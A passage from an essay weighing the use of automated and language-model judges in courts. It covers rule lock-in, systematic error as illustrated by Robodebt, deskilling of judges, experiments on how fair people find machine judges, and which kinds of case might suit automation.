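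Crootof grants that locking in a rule can be useful. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to want the wrong thing later, and a society might protect a rule against torture for the same reason. But the people who lock in a rule also bind later voters who had no say in it, and they may choose rules that suit a company's profits.

Language models also create almost the reverse problem, because developers replace them every few months and a new version can decide differently from the old one. The Wisconsin court changed the law openly in *Wilcox*, but a supplier's update might change the law on late appeals overnight without any announcement. A court could prevent this by keeping the old version indefinitely, but that would lead to the stagnation that Crootof fears. Volokh has suggested replacing machine judges every three years to keep up with changing attitudes. The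 changes would then at least happen on known dates, and a court could publish the cases in which the new version disagrees with the old.

### One error in every case

Suppose 100 judges each get 10% of their cases wrong, for different reasons, while a machine gets 8% wrong. The machine's mistakes may all affect the same people, such as tenants who pay rent in cash and have no bank records. A tenant like that might have a good chance before most of the judges but no chance before the machine, however many times she applies.

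Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used automated calculations to look for people who had received too much in benefits, in a scheme now known as Robodebt. The method spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so somebody who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have been earning all year. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Members of a review tribunal found fault with the method in individual cases, but officials conceded those cases and kept using the method on everyone else. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Robodebt involved neither a court nor a language model, but it shows that appeals to a human can correct individual decisions for years while the system keeps making the same error.

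Volokh points out that many human prejudices are systematic too. If most judges distrust tenants who pay in cash, a tenant who does so gains little from there being 100 judges. Once somebody finds a machine's error, engineers may be able to correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining 100 judges is slower and less certain. The comparison therefore depends a lot on how quickly anyone would find the error and whether the people in charge would want to fix it, which in Australia they did not for several years.

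### Who would learn to judge

Crootof fears that judges who rely on machines will lose skill, and that the job may attract different people, or fewer good ones, if judging comes to mean applying rules mechanically.

Many judges start with small claims and minor offences, where they learn to tell when a witness is lying and when a frightened litigant has left out the important point. If machines decided the easy cases and humans the hard ones, new judges would begin with the difficult ones. The right to appeal to a human is worth less when that human has hardly ever decided a case from the beginning. A court system could keep some simple cases for training, as hospitals do with routine operations, but it would then have to explain to some litigants why they were waiting longer than others.

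### How fair people find a machine judge

Even an excellent machine would do badly as a judge if people did not accept its decisions. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested this in two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Each American participant read one story about a man called John Smith. In the first experiment, Smith wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, asked for bail on a drugs charge, or awaited sentencing for manslaughter, and he always lost. The second experiment used only the bail story.

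The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided and whether John had a hearing. In a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. They also varied whether the decision was "interpretable", which meant that the decision-maker had followed a flowchart, so anyone could trace how much each factor had counted, not that John received reasons. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

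| Change in the story | Effect on fairness, 1,710 people | Effect on fairness, 5,086 people |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Traceable method instead of untraceable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the larger experiment, people rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and a traceable method no less fair than a human who offered neither. But these improvements helped humans about as much as algorithms, so people still rated a human who offered both as fairer than an algorithm that did the same. The result therefore favors algorithms mainly where existing courts give litigants very little.

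Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs contributed to the gap. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of it and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. Whether the decision-maker understood John's point of view explained 12%, and whether John felt he had a voice explained only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. If they are roughly right, better evidence of machines' accuracy could shrink the gap. The researchers did not ask whether anyone could answer for the decision, so the experiments do not measure how much people value that.

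The gap was not significantly larger for prison than for the camera, which is surprising if people think humans matter most when the stakes are high. The differences between stories were much larger than the gap. Based on the published estimates, the average rating was about 4.4 for an algorithm that sentenced John to 15 years, and 3.6 for a human who refused him a refund. Perhaps participants thought he deserved his money back. If so, their ratings of the procedure partly reflected their view of the result.

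Later work suggests that very little human involvement is enough to satisfy people. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, in which some of the human decision-makers reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. This removed the gap in perceived fairness even when the human hardly examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token human makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated machine judges as less fair than human judges but viewed mixed human and machine decisions much like human ones.

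Courts could therefore win public acceptance by having a judge sign decisions she has barely considered. That is a reason not to rest the responsibility argument on public acceptance, since the argument depends on whether a judge has considered the case, not on whether people believe she has. All of these participants were also judging other people's cases. In a laboratory game, people who had seriously broken the rules preferred to be punished by an algorithm when they could not tell how severe the penalty would be, which suggests that people's views may change when the decision is about them.

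### Four kinds of case

The two arguments do not apply equally to everything courts do. Four examples show where a line might fall.

| Case | Need for answerability | Need for balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed debt | Weak | None |
| Parking fine, with appeal to a human | Weak to moderate | Rare |
| Arbitration both sides chose | Weak, because they can waive it | Usually little |
| Defamation trial | Strong | Strong |
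| Criminal trial | Very strong | Varies, often strong in sentencing |

When a debtor does not dispute a debt, there is hardly anything to judge. Germany has let courts process payment orders by machine for decades. The court does not check whether the money is owed, and it tells the debtor so in the order. If the debtor objects, the order stops there and the creditor has to bring an ordinary case. Replacing the clerk who stamps these orders with a machine therefore removes little accountability.

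An "undisputed" claim is usually one the debtor hasn't answered. The debtor may have moved, fallen ill, or ignored the letter. The most useful safeguards are therefore reliable delivery, a form that takes two minutes to fill in, and an easy way to reopen the case later. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) similarly suggests that AI might handle repetitive small claims with digital forms, as long as the parties can appeal to a human judge. But once a debtor files an objection, somebody has to decide between the two sides, so answerability matters more.

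A parking fine is a small penalty under a simple rule, and most drivers would probably rather not wait for a judge. But occasionally a driver stops on a double yellow line because her passenger is having a heart attack, and she needs someone who can see that the rule was not meant for her situation. Sparks and Jayaram point out that appeals to a human bring discretion back, and suggest this may be a reason to automate appeals too. The driver might reasonably disagree, because she is asking for discretion.

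An appeal protects only the people who use it. Suppose a city issues 100,000 automatic fines, 1,000 drivers appeal and 300 of them win. If the unchallenged fines are wrong even a tenth as often as the appealed ones, nearly 3,000 other drivers have paid fines they didn't owe. A city that wanted to protect those drivers would make appeals free, look for patterns in the successful ones and refund everyone affected by the same mistake. It would also name an official who answers for the error rate. A designer or minister can provide this kind of answerability, and it may be enough for a £60 fine.

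In arbitration, the parties agree to have their dispute decided privately instead of in court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both sides have to agree to use it. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews and signs it, so the process is not fully automated.

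Two building firms could go further and agree to let a machine decide their dispute by itself. If having an answerable judge is a benefit to the litigants, as Tasioulas's account suggests, they can give it up in return for a cheap decision in a week. A court may later force the loser to pay, but it would be enforcing an agreement that both firms understood. Construction disputes also rarely require anyone to weigh one fundamental right against another.

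Consent means much less in the camera story. The shop's terms required John to go to arbitration, and few customers read such terms. The shop picks the arbitration provider and may bring it hundreds of disputes, while John brings one. Sparks and Jayaram think a bank's loan algorithm merely passes on the bankers' will if customers have no control over it and cannot contest its decisions. The same would be true of an arbitrator that a shop chose and its customers could not refuse. A consumer should at least be able to ask for a human after the dispute arises, when she knows what she is giving up.

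Both arguments for a human judge apply fully in a defamation trial. The court has to weigh a person's reputation against free speech, and its ruling limits what every other newspaper may print. The two sides could agree to let a machine settle their dispute in private, but they cannot consent on behalf of everyone else who wants to publish or read. The public also has an interest in a judge who explains where the limit lies and whom people can criticise for that decision.

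Criminal trials vary more in how much balancing they require. A shoplifting case may depend only on whether the defendant is the woman in the video, which involves no balancing, and a machine might recognise faces better than a jury. The argument for a human decision-maker is then that someone should be answerable when the state condemns a person, and perhaps imprisons her, without her consent. Sentencing usually does require balancing, because the court weighs the harm she did against her circumstances and the effect of the sentence on her children.

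Delay is another serious drawback of relying on human judges. A defendant who has spent 14 months in prison awaiting trial might gladly take a machine's verdict tomorrow. But the state created the wait that makes this option attractive, so letting her choose is less respectful than it sounds. Innocent people already plead guilty to get out of jail sooner, and a choice between a machine's verdict now and a jury trial next year would put similar pressure on them.

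A case that looks routine can also come to need a judge's conscience, by which Ehrlich means the ability to see that a mechanically correct result is unacceptable. He observes that most cases rarely call on it, though some are entirely about it. For example, a landlord claims two months' unpaid rent, and the tenant admits that she owes it. Then she mentions that she stopped paying when he put a camera outside her bedroom. The court must now consider privacy in a case it had classed as an undisputed debt. A machine could look for such signs and pass the case to a judge, but it would sometimes miss them. Letting either side ask for a judge at any point is a better safeguard, provided that the tenant knows she can ask and doesn't lose her place in the queue by doing so.
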